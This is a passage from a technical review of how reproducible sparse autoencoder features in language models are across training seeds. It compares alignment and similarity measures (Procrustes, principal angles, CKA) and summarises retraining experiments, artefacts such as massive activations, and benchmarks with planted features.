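W is a product of orthogonal matrices and is therefore orthogonal itself, so none of its entries can exceed one. The sum is largest when every wᵢᵢ equals one, which makes W the identity matrix. Solving VᵀRᵀU = I for R gives

R = UVᵀ

with a remaining squared mismatch of ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2(σ₁ + … + σₖ). If some singular values are zero, several rotations fit equally well.

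Researchers use different formulas to turn this mismatch into a "Procrustes similarity", so a score is hard to interpret without its formula. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) divides the sum of the singular values by ‖A‖‖B‖, which gives a number between 0 and 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) divides the remaining distance by the norm of one of the two matrices and subtracts the result from one. If A and B have equal norms, an alignment that scores 0.90 on the first formula scores only 0.55 on the second, and any score below 0.50 on the first is negative on the second.

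Alignment can show that two runs span similar factors, but it can't determine which axes an analyst should name. After alignment, run 2's factors resemble run 1's because run 1 served as the reference. The problem is clearer with many runs, which analysts often align to an average estimated at the same time. Andreella and Finos (2020), in *Procrustes analysis for high-dimensional data*, prove that rotating the average and all the runs together, by any rotation, doesn't worsen the fit. This does little harm when the columns are positions in ordinary space, because it only changes the viewing angle. In the brain scans that Andreella and Finos study, however, each column is a location in the brain, and a rotation mixes distant locations. They make the solution unique by adding a prior that favours small rotations, so the preference for particular axes comes from outside the alignment.

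### Principal angles and subspace overlap

An analyst who only wants to know whether two runs found the same subspace can compute the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are k angles. If all k angles are zero, the subspaces are identical.

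To compute the angles, replace each run's factor directions with k perpendicular directions of length one that span the same subspace. Call the resulting matrices P and Q. The singular values of PᵀQ are the cosines of the principal angles θ₁, …, θₖ. A convenient summary is their mean square:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k = ‖PᵀQ‖² / k

The overlap between two subspaces is the share of a direction's squared length that lies in the second subspace, averaged over random directions in the first.

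The imaginary share-price forecaster from the first section can illustrate how these measures differ. Suppose an analyst trains two SAEs on its activations and picks out three features from each. Run 1's features have perpendicular directions and respond to market stress, oil prices and interest rates. Run 2's directions are the same three after a 60-degree turn within their common subspace. The cosines between them are then:

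| | Run 2, factor 1 | Run 2, factor 2 | Run 2, factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, market stress | 0.667 | −0.333 | 0.667 |
| Run 1, oil prices | 0.667 | 0.667 | −0.333 |
| Run 1, interest rates | −0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

These are the entries of the matrix ⅓[2, −1, 2; 2, 2, −1; −1, 2, 2], whose rows are perpendicular and have length one. Every best match has a cosine of 0.667, so none of the three factors passes the 0.7 threshold, though all three would pass at 0.65. Each factor also has two equally good matches, so the pairing is ambiguous. The first factor of run 2 combines stress and oil prices in equal parts and subtracts half as much of interest rates, so an analyst would probably give it a different name.

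The two runs' factors still span exactly the same subspace. Procrustes alignment maps run 2's factors exactly onto run 1's. The squared entries of the table sum to three, so the overlap is 3/3 = 1, and all three principal angles are zero.

Suppose instead that each factor of run 2 has a cosine of 0.667 with one factor of run 1 and zero with the other two, and that the rest of it lies outside run 1's subspace. The best matches and the PW-MCC are still 0.667, and still no factor passes the threshold, but the overlap is only 0.667² ≈ 0.44. A low matching score alone therefore isn't enough to tell a rotation within the same subspace from a partly different subspace.

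### Chance overlap

Two subspaces can overlap by chance. Take a direction of length one in run 1's subspace and a random set of d perpendicular axes, where d is the number of dimensions of the whole space. The direction's squared projections on the axes sum to one, so by symmetry each is 1/d on average. A random k-dimensional subspace contains k such axes. The expected overlap is therefore

k/d

The overlap expected by chance is 0.006 for three factors in 512 dimensions, so an overlap of 0.44 would be far above chance. With 300 factors in 768 dimensions, chance overlap rises to 0.39, and 0.44 would mean very little. The smallest principal angles can mislead even more. Two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line, so their first principal angle is zero, and the overlap between randomly chosen planes averages two thirds.

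When k equals d, both subspaces are the whole space, so the overlap is one whatever the runs learned. This makes the measure useless for comparing whole SAE dictionaries, which have far more features than dimensions and so normally span the entire activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues instead compare selected groups of features, such as those that rarely reappear in other runs. They find the r directions that best summarise a group in one run, then measure how much of the corresponding group in another run lies in the subspace those directions span. A random r-dimensional subspace would capture r/d of the group on average, which is 52% when r = 400 and d = 768. Because real decoder directions are not evenly spread, a better baseline would be to repeat the comparison with randomly chosen features from the same dictionaries.

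### What linear CKA measures

Many comparisons of neural networks report linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let the rows of A and B be inputs, and subtract each column's mean. Then

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

One can also compute CKA by building a table for each run of the similarity between every pair of inputs, then taking the cosine between the two tables. For the forecaster, a high CKA would mean that trading days that one network represents similarly are also represented similarly by the other. Rotating the factors leaves these tables unchanged, so CKA can be perfect even when none of the individual factors has reappeared. In an example from *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026), a rotation left CKA at 1.000 but reduced a score that depends on the individual coordinates from 0.903 to nearly zero.

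High-variance factors dominate CKA, so a high value does not even show that the subspaces match. Suppose two runs have ten uncorrelated factors each. They share one factor, with a variance of 100, and the other nine have a variance of one and are unrelated between the runs. CKA is then 0.999, but it drops to 0.10 if the analyst rescales all the factors to the same variance.

CKA is also too high when there are few inputs. With 500 inputs and 500 factors per run, two tables of unrelated random numbers have a CKA of about 0.5. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* uses a corrected formula that reduces this inflation.

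### Scoring on held-out data

Procrustes alignment has a similar problem, because the rotation can fit noise. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free angles. Aligning two unrelated random tables with 500 inputs and 500 factors each gives a similarity of about 0.75, computed from the singular values. Fitting the rotation on one part of the inputs and computing the score on the rest keeps fitted noise from raising the score.

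Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, compared three copies of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, trained with different seeds on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For every test image, they recorded the 512 values just before each network's output layer. They correlated the values at each position between two seeds across images, then averaged the 512 correlations. This per-dimension reliability was 0.003, about what unrelated values would give.

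Li and Ni then fitted a Procrustes rotation on a random half of the test images and applied it to the other half, where reliability rose to 0.813. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, it rose from 0.005 to 0.902. The 0.813 figure hardly depended on which seed was the reference (0.812 to 0.814) or on whether the fit used 25% or 75% of the images (0.807 to 0.817). Distances between pairs of images, which rotation does not change, correlated at 0.823 between seeds, and CKA was 0.852.

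Fitting noise can't explain the rise. By a rough calculation, fitting pure noise in tables of this size would give about 0.27 on the images used for the fit, but about zero on the others. The near-zero starting value is another case of rotation ambiguity, since the output layer can compensate for any rotation of the 512 values. The network's last block limits which rotations are possible, because it produces only non-negative values and most rotations would make some of them negative. Even so, the three networks evidently ended up in very different coordinates.

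Li and Ni's result supports claims about the 512 values taken together, but not an interpretation of position 40 on its own, because that position has meaning only relative to the seed that the other seeds were aligned to.

### How flexible alignment inflates similarity

Procrustes alignment allows only rotations and reflections, whereas linear regression can also stretch, shrink and mix the dimensions, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out. A more flexible alignment can recover a relationship that a rotation would miss, but it can also overstate how much two runs share.

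In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this on artificial pairs of 64-dimensional representations, whose true agreement they set in advance by choosing the correlation. They fitted several kinds of alignment on 50,000 points and scored them on separate points. The score was the average cosine between the step from one point to another in one representation and the corresponding step in the other.

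| Preset correlation | Rotation only | Rotation plus scaling of each dimension | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.361 | 0.399 |
| 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.553 | 0.588 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.907 |
| Mean error over nine settings | −0.004 | +0.038 | +0.063 |

The inflation is worst where the true agreement is weak. At a preset correlation of 0.1, an unrestricted linear map overstates the correlation by half. Shang and colleagues found this error even though they scored every alignment on new points, so holding out data does not remove it. A likely reason is that a flexible map can shrink the dimensions where the two sides agree least, so the score depends on the rest.

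Another check is to shuffle the pairing of inputs between the two runs and repeat the whole alignment. The shuffle removes any real correspondence between the runs, so any remaining score comes from the method. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) applies this check to networks that predict protein shapes, and scores each alignment by R², the share of variance it predicts in held-out data. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, still reached an R² of about 0.1 to 0.25 after shuffling. So did canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated combinations of the two sets of variables. The Procrustes alignments had negative R², meaning they predicted worse than the average would.

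*Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) reports the same danger when aligning neural data from different subjects. In simulations where the true agreement was known, a flexible alignment worked well when the subjects fully shared their structure, raising the measured agreement from 0.694 to 0.945 against a true value of 1.00. But when they shared less, flexible alignment could raise the measured agreement above the true value, in one case to 0.837. The paper's measure compares distances between points, which rotations leave unchanged. It therefore can't be used to judge a Procrustes alignment, which would get the same score whether its rotation was right or wrong.

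### Structure from pure noise

Aligning many runs to a single reference and averaging them can also produce a result that resembles the reference even when the runs have nothing in common. The same problem occurs in electron microscopy, where biologists align thousands of very noisy images of a molecule to a template and then average them. If the images contain only noise, the average can still look like the template, which was a portrait of Einstein in the best-known demonstration.

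*Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, 2026) analyses this effect for Procrustes alignment. The template is a three-dimensional cloud of 4,000 points in the shape of Mickey Mouse's head. Yin and Ling generated clouds of pure noise, rotated each one to fit the template as well as possible, and averaged the results. The average of 10,000 clouds clearly showed the head and had a similarity of about 0.9 with the template.

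Any noise cloud slightly resembles the template in some orientation, and the alignment picks the orientation with the greatest resemblance. The similarity is only about 0.02 for one cloud, but every aligned cloud resembles the same template, so the resemblances add up in the average while the rest of the noise cancels. Yin and Ling prove that the average converges to a version of the template stretched or shrunk along its principal directions. More data therefore makes the false structure clearer, and a weak real signal barely changes it.

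The same could happen to an analyst who aligns the factors of 50 retrained networks to those of one chosen run and then presents the average as what the runs have in common. The average would resemble the chosen run to some degree even if the other 50 had learned nothing. To avoid this, the analyst can fit each rotation on one half of the inputs and average the factor values on the other half. Noise in the second half will then average towards zero, because the rotation was fitted without it.

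## What retraining experiments have found

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs can share fewer than a third of their features even when they are trained on the same activations in the same order and differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. Their main experiments used TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest activation values for each input and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty on the sum of the values. They counted a feature as shared only if it matched on both the encoder and the decoder, which is the strict test from the previous section.

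On Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, dictionaries of 131,072 features shared 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42%. The cosine similarities fell into two groups, one of close counterparts and one of largely unrelated pairs, so few of the unmatched features came close to matching.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero. Runs overlapped less when the dictionary was larger or more features could be active at once, and more when training was longer. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty (the common form described in the first section) overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

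### Why other studies report higher agreement

Song and colleagues aimed to show that high consistency is achievable, and reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M. The gap between this result and the 30% figure is smaller than it appears, because 0.80 is an average cosine similarity and 30% is the share of features above a cut-off. The studies also differ in other ways.

| Study | Network and site | Features | Training tokens | Measure | Result |
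|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, output of one sublayer | 32,768 | 8 billion | Share matched on encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | 500 million | Average decoder cosine | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | 1 billion | Share matched on decoder only | 75% |

(Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.)

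In Song and colleagues' results, about 17% of matched pairs had cosines below 0.58, so at most about 83% could have passed a cut-off of 0.7 on the decoder. Requiring the encoder to match as well could only lower that share. They also tried a range of training settings for each type of SAE and reported the settings with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is closer to the best attainable result than to a typical one. The amount of data can't explain the gap between their result and Paulo and Belrose's, because Song and colleagues used far less data and longer training raised consistency in both studies.

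Dictionary size probably explains part of it, but its effect varies. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of features that almost never reappeared rose from 6% to 47% at one layer of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at one layer of GPT-2. Song and colleagues' artificial data suggest why a larger dictionary can raise or lower this share. An SAE with too many features can represent the same true feature in several ways, as the previous section described. An SAE with too few must leave some true features out, and retraining can change which ones. With 80 features for 800 true directions, PW-MCC was only 0.60.

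In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, frequently active features also matched more closely than rare ones. Matched features active more than about 27,000 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.51 for those active at most 2.4 times per million.

The findings conflict on which type of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK first and ReLU well behind, whereas Paulo and Belrose find the reverse, as do Gerasimov and colleagues. One likely reason is that the ReLU SAEs trained by Song and colleagues had many features that were almost never active, which lowers an average over the whole dictionary. TopK also did much better in their artificial test (0.97 versus 0.63, measured against the true directions), but they had set k to the true number of active features, which is unknown for a language model.

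### Ninety-six runs on one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 64 active features, so they could measure how often features reappear much more finely than studies with two or nine runs. Reappearance rates clustered near 0% and 100%. About 52% of the features were stable (found in at least 95% of the other runs) and about 10% were unstable (found in at most 5%). Many of the remaining 38% fell just short of the cut-off for stability. The average rate was about 75%, which is also the expected share of features that match between two of these runs.

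Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each group matters by masking features, or setting their activation values to zero. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), so they masked four unstable features for every stable one. By these averages, masking the unstable features removed about 1.6 times as many activations. Even so, it hardly changed the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed, while masking the stable features lowered it substantially. The same happened when they fed the masked reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

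Automatic explanations also differed between stable and unstable features. Explanations of unstable features mentioned a "substring" more often than those of stable features (38.9% vs. 11.3%) and a "phrase" less often (4.1% vs. 32.0%). A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tro", while a typical stable one responded to "no longer" and related phrases. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 classified 100 features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

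### Do unstable features span the same subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues also claim that the unstable features, though they don't return one by one, together span a subspace that does. If so, the runs would have found the same structure and described it with different axes. They first measured the effective rank of each group, which counts dimensions but gives less weight to those along which the directions vary little:

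effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Here pₖ is the k-th singular value of the matrix of decoder directions, divided by the sum of all its singular values. The effective rank reaches its maximum of 768 when the directions spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. In groups with equal numbers of features, it was 59% of this maximum for features that reappeared in at most 1% of runs, 65% for those that reappeared in at most 5%, and about 81% for stable features.

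In the subspace comparison described in the previous section, the leading directions of one run's unstable group captured nearly as much of a second run's unstable group as the second run's own leading directions did, which is the most that any subspace of the same size could capture. This result is hard to judge because Gerasimov and colleagues report no chance level for GPT-2. The subspaces had 59 to 65% of the dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, and a random subspace of that size would capture 59 to 65% of any group of directions. The true chance level is probably higher, because decoder directions are not evenly spread.

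Better evidence comes from another of their experiments, in which they trained a simple classifier to tell unstable features from the rest by decoder direction alone, then applied it to a different run. It did almost as well there as on the run it was trained on, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.67 to 0.73. Calling every feature unstable would score roughly 0.2 or less. The unstable features therefore occupy a recognisable region of activation space, which is much the same in every run.

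That still doesn't show that the runs found the same structure within the region. If each run drew its unstable directions at random from the same 450 dimensions, individual features would almost never match, but the subspaces would overlap almost as much as possible and the classifier would carry over.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to test whether crowding several features into a small subspace can produce this pattern. The data had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in all directions and the other 20 sharing a plane. The 80 returned in nearly every run. The 20 returned only about a quarter of the time, although the runs recovered the plane itself far better than chance. This shows that crowding can produce the pattern, but the plane takes up only 6% of the artificial space, so the GPT-2 case is much less clear-cut. Gerasimov and colleagues present the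 artificial model as one possible mechanism, not as an explanation of every unstable feature.

### Data and training time

A poorly trained SAE can look finished. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used the same strict criterion for a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B, where BatchTopK is a version of TopK that sets the number of active features per batch of inputs instead of per input:

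| Training tokens | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Strict matches, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction quality barely changed over the same range. One standard score measures how much of the language model's predictive ability survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. For a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 features, this score was 0.979 at 5 million tokens, 0.985 at 50 million and 0.987 for the reference. The automatic explanations also scored about the same, with 0.815 at 5 million tokens and 0.821 for the reference. An analyst using the SAE trained on 5 million tokens would therefore have had good reconstructions and plausible feature names, even though almost none of the features matched the reference.

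Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data, so their 29% match rate does not measure stability across seeds. The SAEs may also have started from the same weights, which would tend to raise the match rate. In two of the three matched pairs printed as examples, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries (2782 in one case, 1507 in the other), which would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started independently. It is also unclear how well two 500-million-token runs would match each other, so we can't tell how far 29% is from the highest rate we could expect.

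Two studies presented at ICML 2026 found that SAEs trained from different seeds reach stable reconstruction before their decoders become similar. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the decoders kept converging for more than 1,000 epochs. The average cosine between nearest features eventually reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when computing time is limited, reconstruction can look finished while decoder similarity is still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement on when the features were active and what they did lagged behind.

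A low match rate may therefore mean only that training stopped too early. But more training does not remove all disagreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' setup, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% as they increased the training data to 10 billion tokens.

### Ways to raise agreement

The choice of sparsity mechanism has a large effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several mechanisms on the same layer of GPT-2, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels.

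| SAE type | Active features | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 71.6% | 2.8% | 87.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

In this comparison, every gain in stability came with some loss in reconstruction. The same trade-off appears within TopK, where lowering the number of active features from 80 to 32 raised the stable share from 50% to 62% but lowered the variance explained from 90.2% to 86.2%. Changing the loss to give more weight to errors in low-variance directions also reduced instability, but made reconstruction considerably worse. Song and colleagues saw no strong trade-off in the settings they tried.

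Gerasimov and colleagues merged the dictionaries of several sparse autoencoders (SAEs), removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. The method requires several full training runs, and the features agree across runs partly because they were selected for reappearing.

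Wang and colleagues report that their ordered SAEs, which put the most frequently used features first, were more consistent on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M than Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size.

A much smaller dictionary can be very stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with only 15 features to sort the sentences a reasoning model writes while solving a problem into types of reasoning step. They retrained it with five seeds and matched features one to one with a cut-off of 0.7. On average, 93.3% of the features matched, or 14 of the 15, with a mean cosine of 0.886. With so few features, an SAE can capture only the largest differences between sentences, which are easy to find again. The result is evidence that the categories don't depend on the seed, but it doesn't establish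 that there are 15 kinds of reasoning step, because dictionaries of 10 or 20 features might be just as stable.

Extra information about the data can also determine the factors. In *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider factors that fluctuate over time and reach the sensors through an unknown nonlinear mixture. They prove that two labelled regimes are enough to recover the factors, up to order, scale and a constant shift, if the factors follow the same law of motion in both regimes and the size of the random fluctuations changes by a different ratio for each factor. They apply the method to sensors on a Norwegian bridge, where wind and traffic change the size of the fluctuations but not the structure of the bridge.

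For example, suppose two factors each have a fluctuation variance of 1 in calm weather, and variances of 4 and 2 in a storm. If an analyst rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the fluctuations are still uncorrelated in calm weather but have a covariance of 1 in the storm. Only the original axes keep them uncorrelated in both regimes. Shuffling the labels destroys this information, because each group then contains the same even mix of calm and storm data. The factors have variances of 2.5 and 1.5 in both groups, and once the analyst has rescaled them to equal variance, they stay uncorrelated in both groups under any rotation.

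Retraining with real and with shuffled labels is therefore a useful control. If the regimes determine the factors, the factors learned from different seeds should match more closely when the labels are real. If they match equally well when the labels are shuffled, something else must be causing the match.

### Artefacts that every run shares

Retraining with a new seed usually leaves the data, architecture, loss and optimiser unchanged, so an artefact of any of these can appear in every run. The feature from the first section that detected repeated share prices was an artefact of the data. The loss can also create artefacts. According to *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, sparse reconstruction can favour merging two true features into one or splitting one into several, even with unlimited data. Runs with different seeds would then tend to produce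 the same error.

Separately trained SAEs sometimes start with the same weights. The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. An earlier study matched features between the SAEs of neighbouring layers in that collection, and it probably succeeded partly because those SAEs shared a seed.

SAE training often leaves some features permanently inactive, and Liu found that a common remedy, resetting them during training, can produce an artefact shared across seeds. In Liu's experiment, resets raised the similarity between seeds to 0.888 at epoch 10, compared with 0.73 after a thousand epochs of ordinary training. Similarity then fell below the level of runs without resets, so anyone who had stopped at epoch 10 would have reported excellent consistency. Resets often point inactive features at inputs that the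 SAE reconstructs badly, and since all runs see the same inputs, these features may well have received similar directions.

Massive activations are a good test case because they produce both a perfectly stable feature and some very unstable ones. They are extremely large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions at a few positions, often at the first token and mostly regardless of the text. Other tokens attend heavily to these positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined ten language models in which the first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layer.

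In five of the ten dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found one or two features that pointed mainly along this component, and these reappeared in every run. They reflect something real in the network, but an analyst who named one after the texts where its value was high could easily mistake part of the network's internal workings for a concept. Closeness to the component also inflates the matching score. If two features each have 70% of their squared length along it, on the same side, their cosine reaches 0.7 even if the rest of their directions are unrelated.

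More often, several features share the job of rebuilding the component. Let v be its direction and c the amount of it in an activation vector. A single feature with direction v and activation value c would be enough. But two features with the directions

0.2v + 0.98u and 0.2v − 0.98u

and activation values of 2.5c give the same result, because the parts along u, a direction perpendicular to v, cancel. TopK has no reason to prefer one solution to the other as long as there are active features to spare. A run that happens to use another perpendicular direction in place of u gets features whose cosine with these is only 0.04. Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. They made up about 1% of each dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them had a match in another run.

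Tiles look very important. If an analyst sets the first of the two features above to zero, nothing cancels the second one's contribution along u, which leaves an error of 2.45c, larger than the signal. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with the roughly half that would lack one in a random 50. Delisle and Tan also tried removing only the part of a feature that lay outside the principal component. This caused 88 to 100% of the damage in the four models they tested, which supports this explanation.

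This result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features matter little. They masked random groups, in which a few dozen tiles would rarely appear together, while Delisle and Tan looked at the top of the ranking. Gerasimov and colleagues also rescaled the activations before training, which may have weakened the effect. Over whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility (0.11 to 0.19).

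On GPT-2, adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised the share of the 50 most important features with a match in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. The penalty favours features closer to v, because the activation values of the pair of features above sum to 5c, against c for the single feature. The network and the data were the same in both cases, so the stability came from the penalty. However, 73% of the 50 features still pointed partly along the principal component, and the number of such features in the dictionary rose from 65 to 1,307. The runs did agree on more than this component, since the average cosine of the remaining parts of the matched features rose from 0.165 to 0.831. But agreement between runs is not enough to show whether the 1,307 features describe GPT-2 better than the 65 did.

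Delisle and Tan's preferred remedy is to remove the principal component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the match rate for the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The match rate for the whole dictionary stayed between 44 and 68%, so massive activations explain why the most important features don't reappear after retraining, but not why so many ordinary features also don't reappear.

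When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed. This rules out artefacts that the SAE would produce regardless of the network, but not those that come from quirks of the trained network or its training text.

### Valid features that do not return

Discarding all the tiles as noise would be the opposite error. No single tile is reproducible, but in every run the tiles add up to the same principal component, which is the largest signal in the layer.

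Paulo and Belrose found many ordinary features that had no counterpart in the other run but were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given only this description, a language model could tell with 86.5% accuracy which passages activated the feature. The closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and a vague description about characters embedded in longer words. The second SAE may have covered legal citations with several broader features, or it may have missed them, but either way the first SAE had found a real pattern in the text. Still, features that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, so stability is some guide to whether a description will fit.

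Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary began with features that all reappeared fairly often, but during the brief further training some of them moved towards directions that reappeared less often. Since that training rewards reconstruction, this suggests that the less stable directions were useful for it.

An analyst can test whether a missing feature is present in another form by trying to predict its activation from the features of the second SAE. The prediction should use only a few features and be scored on new inputs, because 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions can combine to give any direction. If three features of the second run predict the first run's feature well, the two runs have probably divided the same structure differently. The analyst can then claim that the structure is there, but has no grounds for preferring the first run's way of dividing it.

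### Should consistency be a goal?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Reconstruction always improves as more features become active, so it can't identify the right number of active features, whereas consistency falls when that number is too high or too low. Consistency also matters because many groups build on features from public SAEs that come from a single training run. If those features would not reappear after retraining, results about steering or removing them may hold for only one seed.

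Paulo and Belrose interpret the same instability differently. They doubt that there is one true list of features to converge on, and regard an SAE as a useful but not unique way to divide activation space. On this view, a feature that appears in only one run can still be useful, and training several SAEs can find more such features.

The disagreement arises partly because people use features for different purposes. Someone who steers a model with a feature can test directly whether it works, but someone who claims to have found a concept that the network uses needs at least some evidence that the concept doesn't depend on the random seed. Song and colleagues accept part of this, writing that in a one-off study the computing time may be better used for longer training, provided that the study lists the missing consistency check as a limitation.

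Consistency is a risky optimisation target because it is easy to raise without learning anything. Giving every run the same starting weights and data order would make the dictionaries practically identical. Dropping rare features would also raise it, since these match worst. Song and colleagues warn that this could remove features for minority groups, languages with little training text and infrequent behaviours. An auditor looking for a behaviour that occurs only once in a million tokens would then have a more reproducible dictionary with no feature for that behaviour.

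## Tests with known answers and random controls

Retraining can't show whether a factor is correct. To get closer to an answer, researchers can generate data from factors they choose and count how many the method finds, or use random controls, such as a network with random weights.

### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features, each a random direction, in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation vector was the sum of about 20 of these features with random strengths. They made the task easier for the four types of SAE they trained by giving each dictionary exactly 3,200 features and setting the target number of active features to the true average of 20. They counted a planted feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

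In the simpler version of the test, all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also found almost nothing. The features could be recovered from the data, since TopK did so and the data met the spark condition for a typical input. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active features for each input allows fewer alternative solutions.

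In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared about once in 16 inputs and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The uneven frequencies explain much of this gap. In Korznikov and colleagues' distribution, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well while ignoring most of the dictionary. But uneven frequencies can't explain the gap in the simpler version, where no feature was rare and three of the four types still reconstructed fairly well with the wrong directions.

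*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and many form trees, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The SAEs have only 4,096 features because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than their data. Each SAE feature is scored by how well it detects its closest planted feature. The best SAE type, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974.

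Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These had the best reconstruction but recovered the planted features poorly. When the same features were represented in fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved further and recovery got worse, apparently because the more flexible encoder exploited chance overlaps between directions.

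The two groups disagree about which type is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last and TopK first. With 20 active features, the average best cosine was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, and they used different training settings and scores, so the rankings are hard to compare.

Both tests also build every activation vector as a sum of fixed directions, the form that SAEs assume. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to do better on a real network, but one that passes may still fail there. Real activations may be structured differently, and the researchers had to guess how many features to plant and how strongly to correlate them.

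### A wrong solution that every seed reaches

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) planted 256 features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some features came in pairs, with one member active only when the other was. Theory for a simpler two-feature case predicts that the best dictionary merges such a pair. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, using 20 seeds in each of ten settings, to see whether they would recover the features or merge them.

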